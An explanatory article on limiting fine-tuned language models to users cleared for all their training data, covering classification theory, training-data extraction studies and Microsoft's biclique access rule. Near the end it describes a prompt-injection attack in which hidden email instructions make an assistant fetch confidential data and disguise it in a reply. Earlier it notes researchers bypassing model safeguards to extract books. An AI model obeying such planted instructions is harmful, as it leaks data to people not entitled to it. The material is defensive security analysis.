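# Training language models only on data their users are allowed to see

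## Access rights, clearances and what a trained model does to them

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of documents to produce text. Companies, hospitals and governments want models trained on their internal documents as well as the public web, but nearly all of them hold documents that only some of their staff may read. A model can repeat or paraphrase passages from its training documents, as researchers have shown by extracting them, and it contains no record of who was allowed to read which document. The simplest solution is to limit who may use the model. Deciding how strict that limit must be requires older ideas about access to documents, most of which engineers working for the American military developed between the 1960s and the 1980s.

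### Lists, levels and compartments

The most familiar device is the access control list, or ACL: a list, attached to a document, of the people and groups allowed to read it. Multics, an operating system that began as an MIT project in 1965, already used such lists. *Multics Data Security* gives the example of a user called Jones who wants to share a file with the people on a budget project:

```
rew    Jones.*
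re     *.Budget
null   *.*
```

The letters stand for read, execute and write. Jones may do all three, anyone on the Budget project may read and execute, and everyone else has no access. The last line is optional, because a user who matches no entry has no access anyway. Security engineers call this discretionary access control because Jones sets the permissions himself and can change them at any time.

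Governments want stricter protection for their secrets, which works even when the person in charge of a file is careless or dishonest. In the United States, President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set three classification levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order was still the basis of the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification.

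A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with information up to a given classification level. For a Secret clearance, investigators check FBI fingerprint files. For Top Secret, they also review five to fifteen years of employment history, interview the candidate and often use a polygraph.

To open a file, a reader needs both a clearance and a need-to-know, which Lee, Flahavin and Lane (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Information System Security Officer Responsibilities*, define as the necessity of having specific information to perform official tasks. The custodian of the information, not the person asking for it, decides whether that need exists. Some information is also in a compartment, which is closed even to people with the right clearance level unless someone specifically admits them. Codewords on a document show which compartments it belongs to, and a reader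 needs access to all of them. A data owner admits a person to a category of information through documented permission, which Lee and colleagues call "formal access approval".

A document's full label therefore has two parts, a level and a set of compartments, and so does a person's clearance. A clearance (L, C) covers a label (L′, C′) when its level is at least as high (L ≥ L′) and its compartments include all of the label's compartments (C ⊇ C′). Levels can always be ranked, but some pairs of labels cannot. For example, neither "Secret in compartment A" nor "Secret in compartment B" covers the other, and a Top Secret clearance with no compartments does not give access to a Secret document in compartment A.

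### No reading up, no writing down

In 1973 David Bell and Len LaPadula turned this paper system into a mathematical model for computers. In the Bell–LaPadula model, objects such as files carry labels, and subjects, meaning users and the programs that run on their behalf, carry clearances. Two rules apply to every subject, and no user can waive them:

- No reading up: a subject may not read an object whose label its clearance does not cover.
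- No writing down: a subject may not write to an object with a lower label.

The first rule is the one a guard beside a filing cabinet would enforce. The second was new, and it was a response to the fear of Trojan horses, which are programs with a hidden function. Suppose someone without a clearance writes a handy program and leaves it where an officer cleared to Secret will run it. The program then has the officer's rights, so it can open Secret files and copy them into an unclassified file, where its author collects them. Nobody has read up, so the first rule doesn't prevent this. The ban on writing down blocks the copy without anyone having to inspect the program.

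Bell and LaPadula could then prove by induction that if the system starts in a secure state and every step obeys the rules, every later state is secure too. The proof depends on labels not changing. John McLean, a critic of the model, described a system in which an administrator lowers the label of any file on request. This system obeys both rules but does not protect any file. Later versions of the model add a condition, called tranquillity, that labels never change in a way that defeats the policy. Theorists later defined stronger properties, including non-interference, which requires that what a user sees does not depend on data that user is not allowed to see.

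Offices need to move some information to lower classification levels. An analyst may have to edit a Top Secret report into a version for readers with a Secret clearance, which the second rule forbids. The usual remedy is a "trusted subject", a program or person exempt from the rule. The model provides no criteria for deciding which programs or people to trust.

There is also the question of what label a new file should get. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, had proposed an answer in 1969, before Bell and LaPadula. ADEPT-50 was a system for sharing one IBM mainframe among many users, and it kept a running history of each user's session. The history began at the lowest level with no compartments. Each time the session opened a file, the system updated the history in two steps:

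- new level = the higher of the old level and the file's level
- new compartments = the old compartments together with the file's compartments

Any file the user then created took the label the history had reached. Weissman called this the "high-water mark", after the ring that bathwater leaves on a tub. He thought it a good compromise between security officers, who feared labels that were too low, and operations staff, who feared labels that were too high. He conceded that the scheme "tends to overclassify" files created late in a session, because the mark may have risen by then.

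Some versions of the scheme also relabel the existing files that a session has open, which makes the drift absurd. If someone writing a Confidential document looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary becomes Confidential. It becomes Secret when a colleague checks a spelling for a Secret report, and Top Secret when the person who assembles the daily intelligence briefing opens it. Most of the office can then no longer use the dictionary, even though its contents haven't changed.

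### Four security modes

Labels protect a shared computer only if the computer can enforce them, and in the 1980s many could not. American officials therefore approved each system for a particular mode of operation, depending on how much its users' rights differed. Lee and colleagues take their definitions mostly from the Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988). Each middle column shows whether every user must hold a given right for all the information on the system.

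| Mode | Clearance for everything | Formal access approval for everything | Need-to-know for everything | What the computer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing extra |
| System high | Yes | Yes | No | Separate users by need-to-know |
| Compartmented | Yes | No | No | Separate users by need-to-know and by the sensitivity of the data |
| Multilevel | No | No | No | Separate users by need-to-know, access approval and sensitivity |

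In dedicated mode, a system is protected only by controlling who can use it. Every user may see everything on it, so the system doesn't have to restrict what each one sees. The Department of Defense therefore excused systems that ran only in this mode from its timetable for adding access controls, unless the approving official decided otherwise. It let staff do classified work on personal computers, word processors and similar machines where internal security controls were not technically feasible, but only in dedicated mode.

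The Pentagon had learned the same lesson earlier on a much larger system. When it discovered that a Trojan horse could compromise its worldwide command and control network, it restricted the network to people with a Top Secret clearance. This shut out people with lower clearances who had legitimate reasons to use it, but a system that cannot keep data from some of its users is safe only if all of them are allowed to see everything on it.

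### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, software feeds the model a passage, has it predict each next word or piece of a word, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this across the whole collection. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an existing model with a smaller, specialised set of documents, such as a law firm's contracts or a ministry's cables, so information from those documents also ends up in the weights.

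Unlike training, retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, a search program looks for relevant documents and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model writes its answer from that input. Engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Retrieval handles access rights very differently from training. The documents remain separate files with their access control lists (ACLs) and labels attached, and the search program can check the user's rights before fetching each one. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get answers from different documents. If a manager removes someone from a document's ACL, that person's searches stop returning the document as soon as the search program has the new list.

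A file system compares a file's label with the user's clearance at each read. A trained model answering from its weights opens no files, so there is no read at which to check access. It uses the same weights for every user, and changing an ACL does not change them.

### A label for the weights

These security rules were written with files and conventional programs in mind. ISOO has since issued guidance to agencies on using classified information with AI tools (Notice 2026-01), but the argument below is inferred from the older theory and has no official standing.

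Training can be treated as a program that reads many files and writes one new file, the weights. Every document adjusts the same numbers, so the finished weights may depend on any of the documents. A classified report is easier to handle because Obama's order requires the agency that writes it to indicate which portions are classified and at what level, so a reader can lift out an unclassified paragraph. An ordinary model has no separate portions to mark, so the cautious choice is to label the whole file at the high-water mark, which is the lowest label that covers every training document.

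Take a model with only three training documents:

| Training document | Its label | Label of the weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | Secret, compartment A | Secret, A |
| Second | Secret, compartment B | Secret, A and B |
| Third | Top Secret, compartment A | Top Secret, A and B |

The model is labelled Top Secret with both compartments, although none of the three documents carries that label. A reader cleared to Secret in A may open the first document but may not use the model, and the same is true of a reader cleared to Secret in B and the second document. An officer with a Top Secret clearance and access to A may read two of the three documents, but may not use the model because it was also trained on the Secret document in B. The order of training does not affect the label.

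A clearance covers the combined label exactly when it covers the label of every training document, so one check against the combined label replaces a separate check for each document. The same reasoning applies to a company that has ACLs but no clearances, where the people who may use the model are those who appear on every document's list.

The label is probably too high for many models. A model trained on a million documents may retain nothing of the one in compartment B, in which case the label excludes people for no benefit. Under Obama's order, officials with significant doubt about the right level must choose the lower one when deciding how to classify information, but anyone who reproduces or summarises material that is already classified must carry the pertinent markings forward. To drop compartment B from the label, someone would have to show that the document from B left no recoverable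 trace in the weights. Without such a demonstration, nobody can say which models are labelled too high.

The high-water mark could also be too low. Under the same order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that no single item reveals. Models can combine facts from scattered documents, so by analogy a model trained entirely on unclassified papers might deserve to be classified. The high-water mark would still label it unclassified, because that is the highest label on any of the papers.

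The label on the weights also applies to the model's output. In Bell–LaPadula terms, a running model is a subject that has already read all its training data, so it may not write to a lower label. Everything the three-document model writes is therefore initially labeled Top Secret in A and B. If a user pastes in a public memo about parking and asks for a summary, the summary very likely contains only information about parking, but it still gets the full label because the computer cannot tell which phrases came from the memo and which from the weights.

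People do not have this problem to the same degree. An officer with a Top Secret clearance can begin a computer session at the unclassified level and write an ordinary email, since the session's label rises only when the officer opens a classified file. The officer remembers secrets too, but has been vetted and can be held responsible for leaving them out. The model's session starts at the high-water mark and cannot go lower. Someone with the authority to lower labels therefore has to review the parking summary, and each one after it, before it can go to anyone without the full clearance. If staff skip the review and engineers later train another model on the saved summaries, that model also starts at Top Secret, because the summaries still carry that label.

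Retrieval keeps the mark from building up across sessions. A model trained only on public text can start a session unclassified, rise to Secret when the search program supplies a Secret document, and return to unclassified for the next session. This assumes that the operator carries nothing over between sessions, including stored conversations.

Dedicated mode is the only one of the four that suits a model with restricted documents in its weights. Even a system high computer must separate its users by need-to-know, and a single set of weights that answers everyone in the same way cannot do that. An operator could add a filter that refuses certain questions, but users could get past it with any phrasing it failed to catch. It is safer to treat the model as the Department of Defense in 1988 treated a word processor without internal controls, and to allow a person to use it only if that person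 is authorised to see everything in its training data. Adding a document to the training set can then reduce the number of permitted users but never increase it.

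## Experiments that recover training data from language models

Restricting a model to people authorised to see all of its training data excludes many who would never have obtained a restricted passage from it. Whether excluding them is reasonable depends on how easily users can recover training text. Researchers have measured this with published books, web pages, hospital records and secrets planted in training data for the purpose.

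### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised training text if it retains the text closely enough that someone can make the model reproduce it. Extraction is getting the model to do so. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorisation as a fact about the weights and extraction as a fact about the output. Researchers can extract text only if the weights hold it in some form, but the weights may also hold text that nobody has managed to extract. Researchers cannot read a document directly from the weights, so they usually measure memorisation by attempting extraction, and a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the model did not memorise the text.

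In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Cooper describes 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the minimum length that researchers accept, because a shorter match may be a common phrase.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use a finer version that calculates how likely the correct continuation is. It multiplies the probability of each correct token, given all the text before it:

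p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product shrinks quickly. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers count a passage as extracted when p is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. Meeting that threshold takes an average probability of about 87% per token, which models almost never reach on text they have not memorised.

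Membership inference tests only whether a given document was in the training set. The tester already has the document and looks for signs that the model predicts it unusually well. Maricato (2026) points out in *Leak It* that the yes-or-no answer can itself be the secret. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with a particular disease, anyone who shows that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease. Similarly, a successful test on a model trained on one compartment could confirm that a leaked document is genuine.

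### Whole books from the weights

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that models can memorise examples after training on them only once (cited in Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*). Studies in 2022 found that memorisation increases with how often a passage appears in the data, model size and prompt length. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered verbatim training text from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations rather than continue documents.

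Cooper and colleagues then looked at individual works. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They ran the 50-token test at every tenth character of each book. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The passages it could reproduce covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and for 43% of the book each attempt had at least a 50% chance of success. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4% in every model.

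Reproducing a book is harder than reproducing scattered snippets, so the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write *Harry Potter* continuously from a few opening words. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. They also ran the 50-token test on books published after the model's training ended, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. Good guesses are therefore very unlikely to pass the test as memorised text.

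Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages in the collection were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the same model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average leakage rate therefore doesn't mean that every document is safe. Longer prompts also recovered more text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Someone inside an organisation who has a redacted copy or an early draft of a restricted report could supply such a long prompt.

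Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four such models in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs on *Harry Potter* recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok reproduced the text without this step. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and most runs on other books under copyright recovered 10% or less. The companies have since released newer models, but the experiment shows that safeguards can fail when the text is still stored in the weights.

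### Models fine-tuned on private records

Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most would fine-tune an existing one on their own files, and some of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from real private data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose diseases using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the legal category for identifying details in medical records. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found another 98 cases of potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and details of treatment. Between 2% and 30% of outputs repeated a run of 30 tokens from the training data, but this is weaker evidence because 30 tokens is below the usual minimum and medical documents contain many stock phrases.

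Planted secrets allow more control. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of four small models. Their simulated attacker knew the text that came before each address or number, but not the address or number itself. In one experiment they kept the same 50 secrets and the same model, Gemma-2-2B, and varied only how often each secret appeared:

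| Appearances in the training data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets recovered | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

The other models had different thresholds. In the main experiment, the attacker recovered 64% of the secrets from Llama-3.2-1B after ten appearances, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B. After fifty appearances, the attacker recovered 62% from Gemma-3-1B. An organisation therefore could not assume that a number of repetitions that was safe for one model would be safe for another.

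Noor and colleagues also checked whether membership inference could warn of extraction. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one set of runs, a recent membership test scored above 0.96 for several models at telling planted secrets from similar ones left out of training. But it scored only 0.54 across the main experiments at predicting which planted secrets an attacker could extract, which is barely better than guessing.

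Szep and colleagues found a weaker effect of repetition in real records. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, which contain personal names that the plans don't need. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models produced it. Exact recoveries were few. Given the text before a name, Llama 3.2 1B produced the right one once, no better than before fine-tuning. When it was also given the name's first letter, its correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but they covered only 15 distinct names both times. The correct answers before fine-tuning show that a model can guess a common name it never saw in the records. But when the researchers counted any name from the records, not just the right one, the total for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 945 before fine-tuning to 4,803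 after.

The method of fine-tuning may also matter. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which leaves them fixed and trains a small adapter of extra weights. They had each model write 1,000 samples freely and searched these for plagiarism. When each training text was repeated 20 times, more than half of the samples contained paraphrased plagiarism after full fine-tuning, compared with close to zero after LoRA. But Noor and colleagues also used LoRA and recovered most of their repeated secrets from some models, most likely because they supplied the words before each secret. A model that copies nothing when writing freely may still output a secret when prompted with the words that usually come before it, and many people in an office that uses standard forms know those words.

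*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) studied initial training, in which a model starts from nothing. The researchers planted passages between 0 and 256 times in collections of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the collection, so a password that appeared once was memorised better from the smaller one. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training. The researchers recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger collection and placing it early in training. Fine-tuning a public model on internal files does the opposite, because the collection is small and comes last. If the same pattern holds in fine-tuning, which *Hubble* did not test, results from initial training understate the risk to an organisation's own documents.

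Further training can also bring old material back. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that private facts a model had stopped giving in answers could become recoverable after more fine-tuning, though far less so when the facts were random pairings. In a disputed result, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning commercial models on some novels led them to reproduce up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries which may have given away the wording. The study also lacked a control on books that the models could not have memorised. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, and agrees that fine-tuning can expose earlier training data. The 85–90% figure is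 not safe to rely on, but an organisation still cannot assume that a restricted document has gone from a model just because the model no longer repeats it.

### Leakage without copying

All of these tests except the search for paraphrases look for matching words, but a reader can learn a secret without seeing its original wording. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) gives the example of an employee outside human resources who uses a model fine-tuned on confidential pay policies. The employee could learn as much from an accurate paraphrase of a policy as from the policy itself, and a filter that searches for copied sentences would miss the paraphrase.

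Fewer experiments have measured whether an attacker can detect that a detail was in the training data than have measured copying. *Fragments to Facts* (2025) tested whether an attacker with partial information could tell if a sensitive detail, such as a crime, was in the legal cases used to fine-tune a model. The best score was 0.61, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The attack worked better on medical data, perhaps because legal terms are so common in ordinary text that a single case adds little to what the model has already learned.

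A model can also state a fact that none of its training documents contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of Paris, Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving a distance or direction to a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. No single statement identified a city, but together they fixed its position. Asked which city a label stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It also answered questions about the city's country and local food.

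In another task, each training example showed only the results of individual tosses of a biased coin. A statistician would need at least 122 tosses to tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence. The researchers used the probabilities each model gave to identify which coin it had trained on, and were right for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning, which suggests that the models had combined the evidence during training rather than when answering.

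These were artificial problems with thousands of examples about a single hidden fact. On a harder task, the model had to work out which two mathematical functions had produced its data, and it did poorly, though better than chance. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that models of the time could infer hidden facts from the complex evidence found in real cases. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now old.

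Later work has extended the result. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuned models on choices that always favoured the risky option. Some of the models could then describe themselves as risky, although the training data contained no such description. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and concluded that the mechanism behind correct inferences also produces false ones, by linking facts that merely occur together. A user who receives an inferred secret therefore cannot be sure it is true. This makes the secret less valuable to a spy, but the organisation still cannot count on the inference being wrong.

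American classification rules addressed this problem long before language models. Executive Order 13526 covers compilations like the statements about City 50337, which are harmless individually but together identify the place. If the city were a secret base instead of Paris, officials could classify the set of statements, provided that the base's location met the standard for classification.

The order assumes that an official can tell what a compilation reveals by looking at it. No official can do this for a million training documents, and an association between documents may appear only when a user asks the right question. Restricting the model to people who may read every document doesn't fully solve this, because permission to read each document doesn't include permission to know what they reveal together. Such a person could in principle have pieced the documents together by hand, but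 using the model saves most of that work.

### Secrets that appear only once

The experiments that recovered the most training data used text that is least like a restricted file. Famous books appear online in many copies and quotations, while a sensitive fact may occur in only one report. In the controlled test on Gemma-2-2B, the attacker recovered none of the 50 secrets that appeared once, even though the model trained on the data three times. Cooper and colleagues recovered almost nothing from most of the books they tested, and Szep and colleagues recovered few exact names without a hint. Most of these tests also gave the attacker the text that came just before the target, which a real user might not have. On this evidence, a fact that appears in only one document will usually stay hidden.

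Attacks can sometimes recover text that appeared only once or twice in the training data. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, each containing a real email address or phone number, and recovered the exact address or number for 83 of them from the model Pythia-6.9B. Prompts from unrelated documents did not produce the same details, so the model was not producing them regardless of the prompt. This does not establish that each detail appeared only once, but it does show that models can leak text from ordinary documents as well as from bestsellers. Noor and colleagues repeated their attack with ten varied attempts per secret. For Gemma-3-1B, they recovered about 0.2% of the secrets in some groups that had appeared only once or twice, whereas they had recovered none of these using only the model's single most likely answer.

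A rate that low can be tolerable or disastrous depending on what leaks. If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a secret passage each time someone enters the right prompt, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The attacker may not recognise the right answer among so many wrong ones, but some secrets, such as passwords, are easy to check by trying them. A company might accept this risk for its sales reports, but the risk is much more serious for an informant's name, because a single success reveals it and the leak can't be undone.

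Extraction tests can prove that a model holds a passage but not that it does not, because a longer prompt or more attempts may succeed where earlier tests failed. No number of failed extractions can therefore justify dropping a compartment from a model's label.

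## Microsoft Copilot Tuning: only users cleared for every training document get the model

Under a security principle that Bhatt and colleagues published in September 2025, a model made by fine-tuning a public model on sensitive documents "can be provided to a user U only if U is authorized" to read every one of those documents. The principle doesn't consider how likely the model is to reveal its training data, because failed attempts to extract that data cannot show that the model is safe to share. A company that wants a model for a particular group must therefore train it only on documents that everyone in the group may read.

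This rule prevents leaks if the ACLs are right and the starting model holds nothing restricted. The new weights depend only on the public model, the chosen documents and some random numbers used in training. Anyone who receives the model under the rule could already read all the documents, so no question can draw out the contents of a document closed to that person. This holds however much the model memorised and whatever methods attackers use. If a company fine-tunes a model that it has already fine-tuned, users must be cleared for the documents from the earlier round too.

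### Filters, scrubbing and differential privacy

The rule denies the model to anyone who isn't cleared for every training document. Several engineering techniques might let a company give everyone the same model instead. Bhatt and colleagues reject them all as substitutes for an access check, because they make a leak less likely but still possible.

Some techniques clean the data before training. Deduplication removes repeated passages, which models memorise most readily. Scrubbing deletes names, phone numbers and other personal details, and obfuscation adds noise to the data. Scrubbing can work for a phone number, which has a recognisable form, but a plan to close a factory has no such form and may be spread over a budget, a lease and a dozen emails. Software that deleted every trace of the plan would also delete much of what the company wanted the model to learn.

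Other techniques check or alter the model's output. Many companies already run data-loss prevention software, which blocks patterns such as card numbers or medical details. This software cannot trace where an answer came from. If a model tells an employee that managers receive a 15% bonus, the figure may come from a handbook open to all staff or from a pay policy the employee isn't allowed to see, and the answer reads the same either way. Confidence masking adds noise to the model's output to hide signs of memorisation, but it often makes answers less useful and offers no guarantees.

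Engineers can also use regularisation during training, which discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely. But regularisation strong enough to hide the broad contents of a department's files would leave the model of little use to authorised users.

Differential privacy is harder to dismiss because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The training program adds random noise so that the finished model would probably have been much the same without any one document. In its basic form, the guarantee covers any two collections D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible models:

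Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S]

The number ε limits the leakage. At ε = 0 the document has no effect, so the model cannot learn from it. At ε = 0.1 the document can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.11.

This protects one document, but Bob may be barred from a department's entire files. Documents on the same subject repeat and support one another, so hiding each one separately does not hide what they have in common. If two collections differ in k documents, one can get from the first to the second by swapping a single document at a time. Each swap multiplies the limit by e^ε, so k swaps multiply it by e^(kε). A guarantee of ε for one document is therefore a guarantee of only kε for k documents:

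| Documents protected together | Guarantee | Largest change in the probability of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 times |

Real bodies of documents are much larger than this. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, treated each Reddit forum as a security domain, a body of documents that share the same access rule. The domains held 3,000 to 900,000 samples. Protecting the smallest domain as a whole at ε = 8 would require an ε of about 0.0027 for each sample. Yet in the studies that Tiwari and colleagues cite, fine-tuning GPT-2 with ε = 8 for single samples reduced accuracy by 1% to 40%. Models newer than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, may lose less accuracy, but the guarantee for a domain would still be thousands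 of times weaker than the guarantee for one sample.

The figure kε is an upper limit on leakage, and a real model may leak far less. A company that can tolerate an occasional leak might reasonably accept differential privacy for its less sensitive files. Tiwari and colleagues also consider it the more practical choice when there are millions of small domains, such as one for each customer, because training separately for each one would cost too much. It is much less suitable for a company with a few large departments. The noise limits what the model learns for everyone, including people who are allowed to read the files.

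### Documents and groups as a graph

Under the security principle, a company must choose a model's training documents and users together. Bhatt and colleagues draw the ACLs as a graph, with documents on one side and users or groups of users on the other. A line joins a document to a group if the document's ACL includes that group. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of groups in which every document is joined to every group.

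They prove that a company can fine-tune a model on the documents in any biclique and give it to the groups in that biclique without breaking the principle. This follows directly because no line is missing, so every group in the biclique may read every document in it.

Consider a company with five documents and four groups:

| Document | Legal | Finance | HR | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
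| Contract templates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Price list | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Merger plan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay policy | Yes | No | Yes | No |

These ACLs allow five bicliques that can't be extended with another group or document. The size of each is its number of lines, which is the number of groups multiplied by the number of documents.

| Groups that get the model | Training documents | Groups covered | Documents covered | Size |
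|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, Finance, HR, Sales | Handbook | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| Legal, Finance, Sales | Handbook, contract templates, price list | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 9 |
| Legal, Finance | Handbook, contract templates, price list, merger plan | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 8 |
| Legal, HR | Handbook, pay policy | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 4 |
| Legal | All five | 1 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 |

Removing a group or a document from any row leaves a smaller biclique, which is just as safe but less useful.

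The whole company can use a model trained only on the handbook, but only the lawyers can use one trained on every document. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between entity coverage, the share of users or groups that get the model, and document coverage. The company could reduce the trade-off by training several models, but the number of possible combinations of access rights grows exponentially, and training a separate model for every user would be far too expensive.

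### Finding a good biclique

If the administrator already knows which groups should have the model, choosing the documents is easy. A program goes through the list once and keeps each document whose ACL includes all of those groups. For Legal and Sales, it would keep the handbook, the contract templates and the price list. Finance could then have the model too, without any documents being dropped, because it may read the same three.

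If the administrator has no preference, the program has to search for a good combination, and the obvious target is the largest biclique. With four groups, it can try all 15 possible sets, but with 40 groups there are more than a trillion. René Peeters proved in 2003 that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Exact methods can skip many combinations that cannot be the largest, but they are slow when most groups may read most documents, as is common in companies.

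Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that starts from the ACLs the company already has:

1. Take the groups on one existing ACL as the candidate users.
2. Collect every document that all of these groups may read.
3. Add any other group that may read all the collected documents.
4. Discard the result if it has fewer groups or documents than the administrator requires.
5. Repeat for every distinct ACL and keep the largest result.

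The example company has only four distinct ACLs because the contract templates and the price list share one. The method finds the largest biclique, which is the one for Legal, Finance and Sales. If the administrator asks for at least four documents, it returns the one for Legal and Finance instead.

The shortcut can miss the largest biclique. Suppose a company has four documents, each open to Legal, Finance and a different third group. Starting from any of the four ACLs, the method finds one document and three groups, a biclique of size 3. Legal and Finance can read all four documents, which makes a biclique of size 8, but the method never tries that pair because no document has exactly that ACL. Bhatt and colleagues expect such cases to be unusual because, in a typical company, a few ACLs govern a very large number of documents. If an existing ACL matches the users in the largest biclique,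 the method will find it. The search is also manageable, since a million documents under 500 distinct ACLs need about 500 million comparisons between two ACLs.

Missing the largest biclique makes the model less useful but not less secure, because any biclique the search returns includes only users cleared for all of its documents. The largest biclique may not be the most useful, since the calculation gives a merger plan the same weight as a price list, and a group of three people the same weight as a group of three hundred. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weighting users and documents by importance as a later improvement.

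### When several people take part

People also use AI assistants to write to others, who may have different access rights. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email that make the recipient's assistant look up confidential information and put it, disguised, in the reply. Bhatt and colleagues propose that an assistant use only information that everyone in the exchange is allowed to see.

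When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply to her colleague Bob, the search program may fetch only documents that both of them are allowed to read. If Bob copied Charlie into the email, Charlie must be allowed to read them too. For a jointly written document, everyone who can read it must also be allowed to read the sources. If one of these people can't read a useful source, the assistant must get Alice's explicit consent before using it. An assistant that sends emails without her review must leave that source out.

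The same rule determines which fine-tuned model the assistant may use. Suppose a lawyer at the example company emails a colleague in Sales. The assistant may use the model trained for Legal, Finance and Sales, but not the one trained for Legal and Finance, which was trained on the merger plan. If the lawyer copies in someone from HR, the assistant may use neither model, because HR may read only the handbook and the pay policy. For an email to an outsider, it must use a general model that wasn't trained on any company documents.

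Consent works much better for retrieval than for training. Alice can read a retrieved paragraph and decide whether to share it with Bob, but she cannot inspect a model's weights to tell which documents influenced a sentence it generates. If Bob is not allowed to use a fine-tuned model, it therefore must not be used in her exchange with him.

This rule can make the assistant less useful even when nobody is trying to leak information. If a manager copies twenty people into an email, the assistant may be able to use almost no data, and the manager would then be tempted to draft the email alone and add the recipients afterwards. The system would therefore have to check the recipients' rights again when the manager sends the email.

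### The rule in a commercial product

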